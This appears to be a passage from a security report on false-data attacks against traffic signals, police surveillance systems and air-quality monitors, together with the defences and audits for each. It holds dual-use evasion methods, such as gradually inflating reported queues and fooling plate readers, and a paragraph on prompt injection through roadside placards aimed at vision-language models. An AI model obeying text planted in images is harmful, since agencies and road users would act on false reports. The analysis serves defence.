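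In the last row, the attacker can raise or lower any number, including the queues on other roads, and the wait more than triples. The damage depended much more on which numbers she could change, and by how much, than on what she knew. Keeping the network's weights secret would have barely affected this attack, but preventing her from adding ten cars to the report would have stopped it, so the reporting channel is the place to start.

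But that result comes from a system with no filter on its reports. An intersection approach that reports its maximum queue every 10 seconds, day and night, is easy to notice. The stand-in attacker interfered at about three-quarters of the steps and the crude one at every step. Once an agency starts checking reports, knowing the controller and the check will probably help an attacker again.

### What the conflict monitor still prevents

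None of the false-report attacks could give conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time. The Cologne controller could choose only among eight conflict-free phases, and I-SIG's hardware enforced minimum and maximum green times whatever the messages contained. A conflict monitor behind either system would also block conflicting greens if the software requested them.

The monitor gives less protection against an intruder who has taken over the controller. Ghena and colleagues found that it would not stop the intruder from turning every light red or cutting greens very short, because those states are permitted. The intruder could also request forbidden combinations of lights to make the monitor switch junctions to flashing mode, faster than the agency could send technicians to reset them. The agency would soon notice this, but it might blame poor management for a small shift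 in timing between neighbouring junctions.

A maximum green time only partly limits the effect of a false queue. I-SIG had such a limit, but a falsely reported late-arriving car still caused delays by extending greens to the maximum. These delays can be dangerous because ambulances may get stuck in the same queues.

The monitor also protects only the junction. gHale reports that the Georgia project covers the industrial controllers that raise and lower the gates of reversible motorway lanes, where a gate in the wrong position could send cars towards each other. The researchers use a simulated copy of the network to learn how those controllers normally behave.

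### Signatures and plausibility limits

A valid signature shows which certificate signed a message and that nobody has changed the message since, but not that the car is where the message puts it. Chen and colleagues carried out all their attacks with signatures working correctly, and Saleh and colleagues point out that an attacker with a stolen credential can sign false reports too.

Signing still helps because it limits how many cars one person can pretend to be. The attacker described by Saleh and colleagues needs either several false identities or one compromised device that reports a total for the whole approach. The second method takes only one credential, so a controller that counts individually signed cars should be harder to deceive than one that accepts a total from a roadside device. I-SIG lost this advantage in its mixed-traffic mode because it inferred a whole queue from one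 car.

Plausibility checks reject reports that could not be true. I-SIG already ignores positions outside the junction's boundaries, but an attacker can get past that check by reporting a false position inside them. As a first filter that takes little computation, Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether data from the different approaches are consistent and limiting how fast a reported queue can grow.

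A lane that carries at most 1,700 vehicles an hour gains fewer than five in 10 seconds, so a filter could limit queue growth to five vehicles per 10-second step. It would reject a queue that jumps from zero to ten in one step. An attacker who adds four cars per step would pass the filter and reach ten on the third step, about half a minute later. The filter therefore blocks the sudden jump but only slows more gradual attacks. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) similarly found that a self-driving car's false location is much harder to detect when it drifts in many small steps in the same direction.

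Chen and colleagues doubt that any check on the attacker's own data will work, since she can make her car's reported path look perfectly normal. She can even invent cars and report that they drove off when the light turned green. But she can't use radio messages to make those cars trigger a loop detector at the stop line.

### Checking reports against the road

Many junctions already have sensors that the agency controls, and comparing them with the radio messages is the most promising defence in this literature. Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, built a detector of this kind for I-SIG. (Chen is one of the team.)

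Their main difficulty was range. A traffic camera measures cars accurately up to about 100 metres away, but radio messages arrive from more than 300 metres, so an attacker can put her false car beyond the camera's view. The detector covers the gap with a standard model of how drivers follow each other, in which the spacing between two cars is

$$s = v\tau + d,$$

where $v$ is their speed, $\tau$ is the driver's reaction time and $d$ is the spacing when they are stationary. At 10 metres per second, with $\tau = 1.5$ seconds and $d = 7$ metres, the next car should be about 22 metres behind. The detector starts from the cars on camera and works outwards, estimating where each car ought to be. It scores each connected car by how far its report is from the estimate.

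Honest drivers can also get high scores, because they change lanes and do other things the model leaves out. The detector therefore takes the five most suspicious cars and recalculates the signal plan without each of them in turn. If removing a car cuts the predicted delay by more than a set percentage, the detector flags that car.

Shen and colleagues simulated the two attacks from the 2018 study. With every car connected, the detector caught all the false reports and raised no false alarms. With fewer connected cars, it caught at least 95% of false reports at a false-alarm rate of 7%, but only 70% to 79% at a rate of 1%. It still worked when camera errors were three times their usual size. Limiting the wait for extra camera footage to 6 seconds, so that the detector could run live, raised the false-alarm rate by up to 5 percentage points.

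A false-alarm rate of 7% means roughly four to nine false alarms an hour at one junction with no attacker present, based on the 70 to 140 planning steps in each 4,000-second simulation. One typical cause was an honest driver who had stopped in an empty lane, waiting to merge into the queue beside it. Shen and colleagues suggest combining results from several planning steps before acting. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Leaving one car out of a signal plan delays its driver by a few seconds, while revoking its certificate is much more serious.

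The simulated attackers did not adapt to the detector. An attacker who knew about it could choose a position closer to what the model predicts, or cause less delay to stay under the threshold. That would still be a partial success for the agency, since the last step measures the harm itself. Two cooperating cars may be a bigger problem, and the threat model covered only one attacking vehicle. If both cars support the same false queue, removing either one might hardly change the signal plan, so neither would stand out.

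Cross-checks work only if the attacker cannot falsify both sides of the comparison. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) makes this point about sensors on cars, and recommends either hardware that proves a sensor's output is untampered or several kinds of sensor that an attacker would have to defeat separately. According to *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an attacker who knows how the measurements relate to each other can often get past such checks, though this often requires compromising several sensors at once. The same reasoning should hold at a junction. Cerrudo's attack shows that a detector is not trustworthy just because it is in the road. A wired loop and a radar fail in different ways, but a single attack may work on three cameras of the same model on the same network.

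### Misbehaviour detection and attackers who adapt

Misbehaviour detection means judging whether a sender's messages are plausible and ignoring or excluding the sender if they are not. The detector by Shen and colleagues is one example. *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns* (2025) lists others for motorways, including an optimisation method that looks for inconsistencies in data from vehicles that report their journeys, and a statistical model that identifies vehicles subtly altering traffic flow.

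Defences of this sort are hard to judge until somebody tries to get around them. Saleh and colleagues want future defences tested against an attacker who reacts to them. Some recent work moves in that direction, mostly outside signal control. In *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation*, Huisman and Murguia (2025) studied cars that follow each other automatically and let the attacker switch from one sensor to another at any moment. Their scheme runs controllers on different subsets of sensors, compares them by majority vote and hands control to a healthy one. It needs enough uncompromised sensors to win the vote, the same weakness as in the three river gauges example. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) applies adversarial training to detecting false data in route guidance, a neighbouring problem.

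### Robust training and repairing the input

Another approach is to train the controller on false data so that it learns to cope. But if an attacker's report is identical to what ten real cars would have produced, no amount of training will let a controller that receives only the reports tell the two apart. It can learn to be cautious about sudden queues, though it will then be slower to serve real ones. To do better, it needs information from another source.

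Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, repair the controller's input and leave the controller unchanged. After a separate system flags readings as suspect, their program estimates the traffic from the previous readings and signal phases and passes that estimate to the controller. The program uses a diffusion model, the type of network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

The new method was tested on simulated streets in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. Some of the attackers could query the controller and choose the most damaging false readings. In one of the worst cases in Jinan, the average journey took 521 seconds with an undefended learned controller, compared with 428 seconds under fixed timing. RobustLight, an earlier defence, reduced it to 388 seconds, and the new method reduced it to 286. The average improvement over all the attacks was much smaller, 6.77%, apparently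 measured against RobustLight. The new method did worse than RobustLight in some cases, including one with plain random noise.

The program also recovered much of the missing pattern in an hour of readings from a real junction with half of the 12 detector channels switched off. In a separate trial, a system with real radars and a commercial signal controller ran for just over nine hours. These tests are a good sign that the method could run on a street, but they covered missing data and computing speed, and neither included an attacker.

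Of the signal-control defences covered here, this one has been tested against the most adaptive attackers, but they targeted the controller rather than the repair program. They could also raise or lower readings, within a limit, in ways that real traffic might not produce. A false queue that looks like an ordinary one may give the program nothing to repair. The program would also run only after a detector had flagged an attack, a step Li and colleagues skipped by applying the repair to every attacked reading. Any attack the detector missed would reach the controller unrepaired.

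### Text in the camera's view

An agency that switches from counting cars to asking an AI model what is happening on the road gives attackers another way to supply false data. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, reads any writing in the image, so prompt injection can come from the roadside. Someone could put up a placard on a bridge, or lettering on the side of a lorry, telling the model to report the road as clear. They would not need a radio, a certificate or network access. Writing can also mislead the model without giving it an order, for example when the model names an object after the label stuck to it.

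A conventional vehicle counter is vulnerable to evasion, but a placard cannot give it instructions, as one could a vision-language model. The risk from such a model depends mainly on how the agency uses its answer. An operator who gets the model's description alongside the image can see the placard. If the answer selects a signal timing plan, the agency should first check it against a loop detector or radar, as it should with a reported queue.

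## Evasion, false alarms and corrupted records in public-safety systems

A signal controller can check a radio message against a wire loop in the road, but a police officer who gets an alert usually has only the photograph or sound clip that triggered it and any database records on the plate or person. Attackers can mislead the police by changing what the sensor captures, triggering false alarms, or tampering with the records that officers and software rely on.

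### Number plates

A plate reader first finds the plate in the picture, then turns that part of the image into characters. If the first step fails, the system has no plate to check, and if the second fails, it checks the wrong plate, which may belong to somebody else. Both steps go wrong even without an attacker. The detector on one Flock camera classified a motorcyclist's American flag patch as a plate, according to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*.

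Zha and colleagues (2020), in *RoLMA*, tested a deliberate attack on HyperLPR, an open-source plate reader, by calculating where small spots of light on a plate would change its output. On edited images, they caused a wrong reading in 97% of attempts and a reading of their choice in 89%. With real plates, the attack worked 91% of the time, and about 94% of the people they asked could still read the plate. But they knew which program they were attacking and could photograph the plates themselves. A police camera catches a moving car for a fraction of a second, often in infrared at night, and its software is usually secret.

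Drivers can use simpler methods, such as covering part of the plate or copying the number of another car of the same model. The camera reads a copied plate correctly, but the hotlist check finds nothing and the owner of the genuine plate gets the fines. Better character recognition would not help, because the error is in assuming that the plate belongs to the car. An agency could detect copied plates by looking for the same number at two places too far apart to drive between in the time separating the two readings.

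In a trial published in 2018, police in Vallejo, California, found that 37% of alerts from their fixed license plate readers came from misread plates. Even a fairly accurate reader can produce a rate like that because so few passing cars are on the hotlist. Suppose 5 of every 10,000 cars are listed and the reader misreads 3% of plates, or 300. If 1 in 100 of those misreadings matches a listed plate, officers get three false alerts alongside about five true ones.

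### Faces

Live face recognition raises an alert when the best similarity score between a passer-by's face, $x$, and the faces on the watchlist, $g_1, g_2, \dots$, reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\max_i s(x, g_i) \ge t.$$

To avoid detection, a wanted person has to keep their match score against their own photograph below the threshold $t$. Impersonating someone else requires a score above $t$ against that person's photograph. Avoiding detection is easier, because a lowered head or bad light already reduces the score. Raising $t$ reduces false alerts but makes avoiding detection even easier.

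Laboratory accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well facial recognition finds people who are trying to evade it. In NIST's 2018 tests, which used mostly posed pictures, the best algorithm failed in only 0.2% of searches through photographs of 12 million people, and later algorithms have done better. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the live system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police by having volunteers walk past the cameras during real deployments. At one of the settings tested, with a watchlist of 10,000, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the list and wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. It missed the other 11% even though they were not trying to avoid recognition.

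The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. It cannot count the wanted people who walked past unrecognised, so the published data from street deployments cover false alarms much better than evasion.

In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a printed photo, a screen or a mask in place of a bare face. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (NIST, 2023) tested 82 detection algorithms from 45 developers against nine types of these attacks, and the results varied widely by type. An agency told that a detector is "99% accurate" therefore needs to know which types of attack it was tested against.

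Morphing corrupts the stored photograph instead of the live one. Software blends two people's faces into one picture, and one of them uses it to apply for a passport. The other can then travel on that passport, because the blend scores above $t$ against either face. The border camera makes no error in the usual sense, since the traveller does match the photograph on file.

NIST published guidance on detecting face morphs in August 2025. Detectors that examine a single photo caught up to 100% of morphs made with software they had been trained on, with false alarms on 1% of genuine photos. Their detection rate could fall well below 40% on morphs made with unfamiliar software, and a forger can choose such software. Detectors that also had a second, genuine photo of the person were more consistent, catching between 72% and 90%. An office that takes the photograph itself removes most of the opportunity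 to submit a morph.

### Patterns, guns and knives

Researchers have also designed printed patterns that hide a person from a detector. A flat printed patch works poorly on a moving body because cloth folds. *Adversarial T-shirt!* (Xu and colleagues, 2020) accounted for this folding in the pattern's design and tested the shirt on film. The shirt defeated a widely used detector in 74% of cases when the pattern was added by computer and 57% when someone wore it. An earlier type of patch succeeded in 18%. The researchers knew the detector's internals, and that detector is now old. A shirt made for one detector may work much less well against another, so the 57% figure is not an estimate of the chance of getting past a city's cameras.

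People carrying guns rarely need special techniques to evade gun-detection software. Software that looks for visible guns in camera footage cannot find one under a coat, and a gun must be close enough to a camera to fill enough pixels. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school's detection software, made by Omnilert, raised no alarm, and school officials said the gunman had been too far from the cameras.

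Walk-through gates have the opposite problem because they have to let laptops and keys through. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against Evolv, a leading maker of these gates, in November 2024 over claims about what its scanners could detect. It cited a school where a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. Operators can make the gates more sensitive, but then they have to search more bags. When New York City tried Evolv's gates in its subway in 2024, the police scanned 2,749 people, found 12 knives and no guns, and had 118 false alarms.

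### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software, running on the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible gun. Taki Allen, 16, had put the packet in his pocket and was sitting outside the school after football practice. Police officers arrived with weapons drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no gun.

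The BBC reported that reviewers had looked at the image and found no threat, but the principal missed their message and contacted the school's safety team, which called the police. Omnilert said it regretted the incident and that "the process functioned as intended", meaning that the software had flagged something for people to verify.

This error involved no deception by the student or anyone else. The case still bears on manipulation because it showed that an alarm at that school could bring armed officers even after someone had cancelled it. A person who wanted to send them to a particular student would only need to show the camera something the software tends to misidentify.

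There is better evidence on gunshot alarms, because two cities have audited theirs.

### What the gunshot audits counted

Chicago's inspector general (2021) examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. New York City's comptroller (2024) sampled months from 2022 and 2023 and found that between 8% and 20% of alerts were confirmed as shootings. In June 2023 the figure was 13%.

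The vendor, now called SoundThinking, claims an accuracy of 97%. That figure and the auditors' can both be true. The company counts an alert as correct unless police report a mistake, even if officers couldn't confirm gunfire. The auditors' figures understate accuracy, since a person can fire into the air, pick up the casing and leave nothing for officers to find. The share of alerts caused by real gunfire lies somewhere between, and neither method can determine it.

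Both methods also fail to identify staged alerts. If someone plays a recording of gunfire to draw a patrol away from another street, officers will arrive, find nothing and close the call as unfounded. Thousands of other calls end the same way, so the record of the hoax would look the same as theirs.

### One real alarm in 1,001

Suppose a school district's cameras raise ten false gun alarms a day. A real gun appears once in 100 days, and the software catches it. Over those 100 days the staff receive 1,000 false alarms and one true one, so the probability that a given alarm is real is

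$$\frac{1}{1{,}000 + 1} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Software that raises ten false alarms a day could still be very good. If the district has 500 cameras and the software checks one frame a second from each for ten hours, it examines 18 million frames a day, so ten false alarms is one per 1.8 million frames.

When 1,000 of every 1,001 alarms are false, staff quickly learn to dismiss them without looking, and dismissing the one real alarm could get people killed. Anyone planning to bring in a gun benefits from this habit and can strengthen it by causing more false alarms in the weeks before.

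A forged alarm is hard to notice for a related reason. If false alarms arrive at random at an average of ten a day, the daily count will typically vary by about three either way ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$), so one extra will not stand out and nobody will investigate who caused it. If the district instead had one false alarm every ten days, two forged alarms in a week would stand out. Reducing ordinary false alarms therefore makes forged ones easier to notice, which gives agencies a reason to do so even when each false alarm does little harm.

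An agency can respond to every alarm instead, but then anyone who forges an alarm can control where armed officers go. In Baltimore County, the most forceful response came when the evidence was weakest.

### A picture of a broken bridge

In the early hours of 4 December 2025, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains over Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. A small earthquake had shaken the area the evening before, and a picture on social media appeared to show the bridge badly damaged. Inspectors found the bridge sound, and trains resumed after about an hour and a half. Network Rail said the hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

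The BBC reported that the image appeared to be AI-generated, based partly on a journalist's check with an AI chatbot, which is weak evidence on its own. The inspection settled the more important question of whether the bridge was damaged. Somebody made the picture, so it began as a deception, but it is much less clear who made it and whether they meant to stop trains. People who shared it may have believed it was real.

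The fabricated picture of a damaged bridge was close to false data injection, like a hoax emergency call. No AI system at Network Rail misread anything. AI made the picture easier to fabricate and more convincing, and the timing helped because damage to a bridge was plausible just after an earthquake.

Network Rail's decision looks right even in hindsight, because stopping night trains for an hour and a half does much less harm than running one onto a broken bridge. But the same reasoning will apply to the next picture, and a hoaxer who sent one every night would cause the railway far more trouble than he took himself. The railway can defend against this with a faster way to check the bridge, such as a fixed camera or a sensor on the structure, under its own control.

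### Flock's cameras and accounts

Manipulating an alarm affects one response, but the records police systems rely on last longer and are shared more widely. Flock's license plate readers are the case with the most public evidence, though the company and its critics dispute nearly all of it.

The weaknesses found first were in the devices. In May 2025, Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025) acknowledged several in its plate readers and gunshot detectors, including login details built into the device. The company rated them low in severity because an attacker would need to handle the device, and it saw no need at that point to remediate devices already in the field, although it planned software updates. Jon Gaines, a security researcher who had bought a Flock camera second-hand, published a longer account that November. Someone holding the camera could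 install software of their choice on it in less than 30 seconds, according to Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?*

Flock Safety (2025) replied that an attacker would need physical access and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware". Its security chief later accepted the findings as legitimate but of low severity. Castaldo (2026) wrote in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity* that the camera had never gone to a customer and lacked the updates a device receives when it connects to Flock's cloud.

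Physical access is less of an obstacle for cameras on poles beside public roads than for equipment in a locked server room. In September 2026 a group of hackers called stegan0gram pulled down a working roadside camera and copied almost all of its data. Constantin (2026), in *Why just destroy them*, reports that they found an encryption key on the device that unlocked much of its video and many of its still images, though much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. The need for physical access still limits the scale of such an attack, because attackers must reach each camera in person.

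Stolen passwords are a bigger concern, because they work from anywhere. On 3 November 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock, in a letter published by Wyden's office (2025). Flock offered multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, but did not require it. Using a security firm's public tool, congressional staff found that malware had stolen the passwords of at least 35 Flock customer accounts. This figure does not show how many accounts were broken into, and Flock's customers include businesses as well as police.

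Wyden and Krishnamoorthi also described a federal drug agent who ran searches using the account of a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois. The detective confirmed that members of his task force commonly used his login. About 75% of Flock's police customers had joined a program that lets them search one another's data nationwide, so a weak password in a small department could expose sightings from cities with well-protected accounts.

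According to Jalopnik, Flock said that 3% of its police customers had declined to turn on multi-factor login, and it made the feature compulsory only in August 2026. If the lawmakers' figure of more than 5,000 police departments is right, 3% is at least 150 departments, and attackers could have gotten in through any of them.

### Exposed cameras and a disputed breach

Late in 2025, live pictures from at least 60 of Flock's Condor video cameras were accessible on the internet without a password. Castaldo blamed a mobile carrier that had moved the cameras to the public network, and wrote that visitors could not control a camera or delete or modify its recordings. 404 Media, which reported the exposure, described open administrator pages on which visitors could change settings. The two accounts conflict on whether outsiders had any control, though both may be partly right, since changing a camera's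 settings is different from changing its recordings.

In November 2025 another researcher, Joshua Michael, found that Flock's website would give him an access token without a login. He used it to copy a database of device locations and told the company, saying he had modified nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Flock seeks to have security researchers' map of Flock cameras taken down* reports that Flock apparently fixed the flaw in January 2026, after he published his findings. His map lists 335,701 cameras, nearly three times the 120,000 the company usually cites, though the two counts may not cover the same devices.

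Flock has insisted throughout that nobody has broken into its central systems. In June 2026 it repeated that its cloud platform "has not been hacked" (Flock Safety, *What Makes a Public Safety Platform Secure?*, 2026). On 25 September its lawyers sent Michael a demand letter. They wrote that someone had used an exposed access key to enter Flock's system unlawfully and take confidential data, according to *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* by van Pelt (2026), a critic who publishes investigations of the company. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Flock learned of the access after June or does not regard that system as part of its cloud platform.

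Bishop Fox, a security firm hired by Flock, tested Flock's products in 2026. The full title of Flock Safety's *Flock Security Testing 2026* (2026) includes the words "Critical and High Findings Fixed and Independently Verified", so Bishop Fox found more serious problems than those Castaldo had called low in severity. Van Pelt objects that Flock released a summary and not the findings, which leaves an outside agency unable to judge what the serious problems were.

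### Reading a record and altering one

People use "hacked" for both copying data and changing it. Copying harms the people whose movements are in the database. Changing the data could also make police stop the wrong car or lose track of the right one, which is manipulation as defined earlier. Public evidence on the two is uneven.

| Case | Reading | Altering |
|---|---|---|
| Second-hand camera, 2025 | Pictures stored on the device | Researchers could install software on the device, which was not connected to Flock's cloud |
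| Stolen and shared passwords | Searches of the national database through a shared login | None reported |
| Condor cameras open to the internet | Live video | Disputed |
| Database copied by Michael | Device locations | None, by his account |
| Camera taken down in September 2026 | Video, images and software | None reported |

Outsiders have read Flock's data several times, but the accounts of these cases don't describe anyone inserting a false sighting into the shared database or a false plate into a hotlist. Gaines's result comes closest, because software installed on a camera might be able to change what the camera reports. To show that this would corrupt police records, a researcher would need to test, with Flock's permission, whether its servers accept a false sighting from a connected camera.

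Read-only access can still help someone who wants to manipulate the system. A map of the cameras shows a driver which roads to avoid. Jalopnik reports that researchers found exposed keys giving access to hotlist records, from which a thief could learn whether police were looking for his car. The copied camera also contained the detection models, which WIRED ran on test footage, according to Digital Trends. Access to the models exposes them to the kind of calculated attack that Zha and colleagues made on open-source software.

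Incorrect records already have serious effects without forgery. Tom's Hardware mentions a car reviewer whom police "ambushed" in a store car park and detained for an hour because of a typing error in a police report. Someone who could add one false line to the same records could presumably trigger the same police response.

An accurate record can still mislead investigators. Lindsey Isaacs of Florida spent 13 days in jail after a Flock camera photographed her Dodge Durango about three miles from a crash that killed three people, according to KCUR's *U.S. Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri raises privacy alarms* (2026). A witness had described the car in the crash as a maroon Durango, but hers was black. Prosecutors dropped the case and later charged another driver. Flock argues that its camera reported her location accurately and that investigators should have treated the sighting as possible evidence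 in her favour. Because the record was correct, no defence against tampering would have protected her.

### Insiders and the audit log

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into Flock in August 2026. He asked for a list of known or suspected misuse since 2021 and for files on the cameras' accuracy and security, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, declined to testify at a Senate hearing on 23 September and answered in writing. Biometric Update's *Flock's nationwide surveillance network faces mounting scrutiny* reports that Hawley said the company had acknowledged doing "very little oversight of client searches". Flock relies on police departments to check their own officers.

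On the day of the hearing, prosecutors in Indianapolis charged five current or former officers over improper searches, which are misuse rather than manipulation. According to court records, one of them made more than 4,400 searches between December 2024 and August 2026 concerning his wife, a man he suspected she was seeing and one of her friends.

An audit log records who searched for what and why, so an officer who gives a false reason for a search corrupts the record that could expose him. Flock has made misuse detection mandatory, now requires case codes, and has replaced free-text reasons with a list of offence categories. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff asked in September how that would stop an officer from picking a false category. It probably wouldn't, and the list also removes the odd or careless explanations that might have alerted a reviewer. Checking the case code against the department's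 case files would give stronger evidence that a search was legitimate, because a dishonest officer would then have to falsify two records.

Audits catch some suspicious searches, but how many they miss is hard to know. Atlanta's police audited 115,578 searches made since the start of 2026 and flagged about 79 (0.07%) for further review, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026). The low rate could mean that misuse is rare in Atlanta or that careful misuse looks like ordinary work. Restricting access is a simpler step. After finding misuse, the sheriff of Hall County, Georgia, said he would cut the number of people with access from 124 to 24.

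Settings can be wrong, as well as reasons. Boston began a trial of about 45 cameras in April 2025 under a contract that required Flock to keep the city's data separate. Police confirmed with the company that sharing was off, but three days into the trial they discovered that outside agencies could see the data. The city attributed this to a vendor error. Boston has not established whether anyone viewed the data, and it has since stopped using Flock. The record police relied on was Flock's assurance about a setting, which was false even though no one meant to deceive them.

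### Crime prediction and the records behind it

Predictive policing software estimates where crime is likely based on records of past crime, and police use the estimates to decide where to patrol. A false crime record can influence patrols in a whole district for as long as the software uses it, while a false hotlist entry affects one car until somebody removes it.

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing software while under official scrutiny for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise unlawful policing. In nine of them, it found evidence that records from the period of bad policing may have fed the software. "Dirty data" includes records that officers falsified, for example to make crime figures look better, and records of stops and arrests that reflected prejudice. Cities disclosed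 little about the software's training data, so the connection is often an inference from dates and documents.

Much of the corruption in police records is not poisoning in the strict sense. An officer who invented grounds for a stop did so to justify the stop or improve his monthly figures, years before anyone trained a model on the record. A commander who deletes burglary records today, knowing that the software will then send patrols elsewhere, is poisoning it. The software may learn the same error in both cases.

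*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of coloured balls in an urn to explain why such errors can persist. Each ball stands for a recorded crime in district A or district B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol that ball's district. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. With $a$ balls for A and $b$ for B, the chance of patrolling A is $a/(a+b)$. Police can only record a crime where they have gone, so past records affect which new crimes are recorded.

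Let a patrol find a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ in district A and $\lambda_B$ in district B. On average, each day adds $\lambda_A a/(a+b)$ balls for A and $\lambda_B b/(a+b)$ for B. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{da}{db} = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_B}\cdot\frac{a}{b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{a}{a_0} = \left(\frac{b}{b_0}\right)^{\lambda_A/\lambda_B},$$

where $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the starting numbers. Suppose A really has twice as much crime, with $\lambda_A = 0.6$ and $\lambda_B = 0.3$, and the records start level at 50 each. A fair division would give A two-thirds of the patrols.

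| Patrols so far | Recorded crimes in A | Recorded crimes in B | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| About 420 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| 1,750 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| 9,750 | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |

A's share passes the right level after about 420 patrols and keeps rising. More patrols in A produce more records there, which lead to more patrols, until B gets almost none. By the last row, based on the records, A would appear to have ten times as much crime as B, when it has twice as much.

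If the two districts have equal crime, the average share stays where it starts, and a manipulator gains most. If each district starts with 50 records, every patrol finds one crime, and somebody adds 25 false crimes to A, then A has 75 of the 125 records and gets 60% of the patrols. After another 1,000 patrols, A has an average of 675 records to the other district's 450, so its share is still 60%. A's total includes 100 real records that it would not otherwise have had, and an auditor who checked them would find them all genuine. If the 1,000 new records had come from residents' reports, split equally, A's share would have fallen to 51%.

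Ensign and colleagues suggest a correction. When a patrol finds a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if the two colours differ. If A's share is $p$, A gains a record with probability $p\lambda_A(1-p)$ and B with probability $(1-p)\lambda_B p$. Both contain the factor $p(1-p)$, so new records arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$, whatever the urn contains. In the first example, A's share would settle at two-thirds. In the second, the effect of the 25 false records would fade just as it does with residents' reports. The correction doesn't help against someone who keeps adding false records, because it assumes that each new record is true.

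Real police forces differ from the urn model in ways that weaken the loop. Residents report many crimes regardless of where police patrol, and Ensign and colleagues found that including these reports reduces the runaway effect without necessarily ending it. PredPol, the best-known vendor, said it used crimes reported to police, not arrests. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the software and days when they followed human analysts. Some of those researchers had helped develop the software. The analysts used the same police records as the software, so the comparison can show that the software was no worse than they were, but not that the records were sound.

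## Tampered measurements in environmental monitoring

In environmental monitoring, the people who gain most from a false reading often maintain the sensor, whereas most manipulators in traffic and policing are outsiders or insiders with a login. A power station, for example, measures the gas in its own chimney, and a city's environment bureau may have access to the air monitors its superiors use to judge the city.

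Strict accountability can strengthen the motive to tamper with measurements. Chinese officials responsible for serious environmental damage are now accountable for it for life, even after they leave their posts, according to Xinhua's *China tightens accountability for officials regarding ecological, environmental damage* (2026). This gives officials a reason to keep damage out of the data as well as to prevent it.

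### Cotton in the air samplers

In early 2016, environment officials in two districts of Xi'an, in north-west China, lowered their pollution readings by stuffing cotton into the air samplers. The stations belonged to a network of more than 1,300 that the environment ministry in Beijing controlled directly. A company from another city maintained the Chang'an district station, and local officials had no right to enter it. On 4 February the station moved to a university roof. The head of the district's monitoring unit used the move to get the key and memorise the password, according to a summary of the judgment on InforMEA, a UN-backed portal for environmental law.

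The tampering began the next day. He and three subordinates had done it 28 times by 6 March, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). He told the court that the director of the district bureau had ordered him "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings".

The cotton blocked some of the dust, which lowered the readings so much that they no longer matched those from nearby stations. Ministry staff in Beijing saw that the station in Yanliang district was reporting about 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre while nearby sites were reporting more than four times as much. In Chang'an on 5 March, the reading for coarser particles dropped from 361 to 213 in three hours, while the average at neighbouring stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon it jumped from 188 to 426 within an hour while the neighbouring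 readings barely changed, presumably because somebody had removed the cotton. Two subordinates deleted the station's surveillance footage on 7 and 9 March, after the ministry had already received the readings.

In June 2017 the Xi'an court sentenced the five Chang'an defendants to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer information system. Two officials from Yanliang got 17 and 19 months for the same offence. The court reasoned that the sampler was an integral part of an automated system that sent data to Beijing every hour, so blocking its air inlet made a computer system malfunction. The bureau director, who argued that he had only acquiesced, got 19 months. The court considered the consequences severe partly because the ministry had already used the false data to rank the air quality of 74 cities. China's supreme court made the judgment a "guiding case", which other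 courts are expected to take into account.

### What Chinese law now forbids

The Xi'an court relied partly on the Environmental Protection Law. A new Ecological and Environmental Code replaced that law and nine others on 15 August 2026, as the Fujian Provincial Department of Finance's *以法典之力护碧水蓝天 以法治之基筑生态屏障* (2026) explains. The Code forbids interfering with sampling, swapping samples, altering measurement conditions and fabricating records, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). The computer offence falls under criminal law, so it does not depend on the repealed law.

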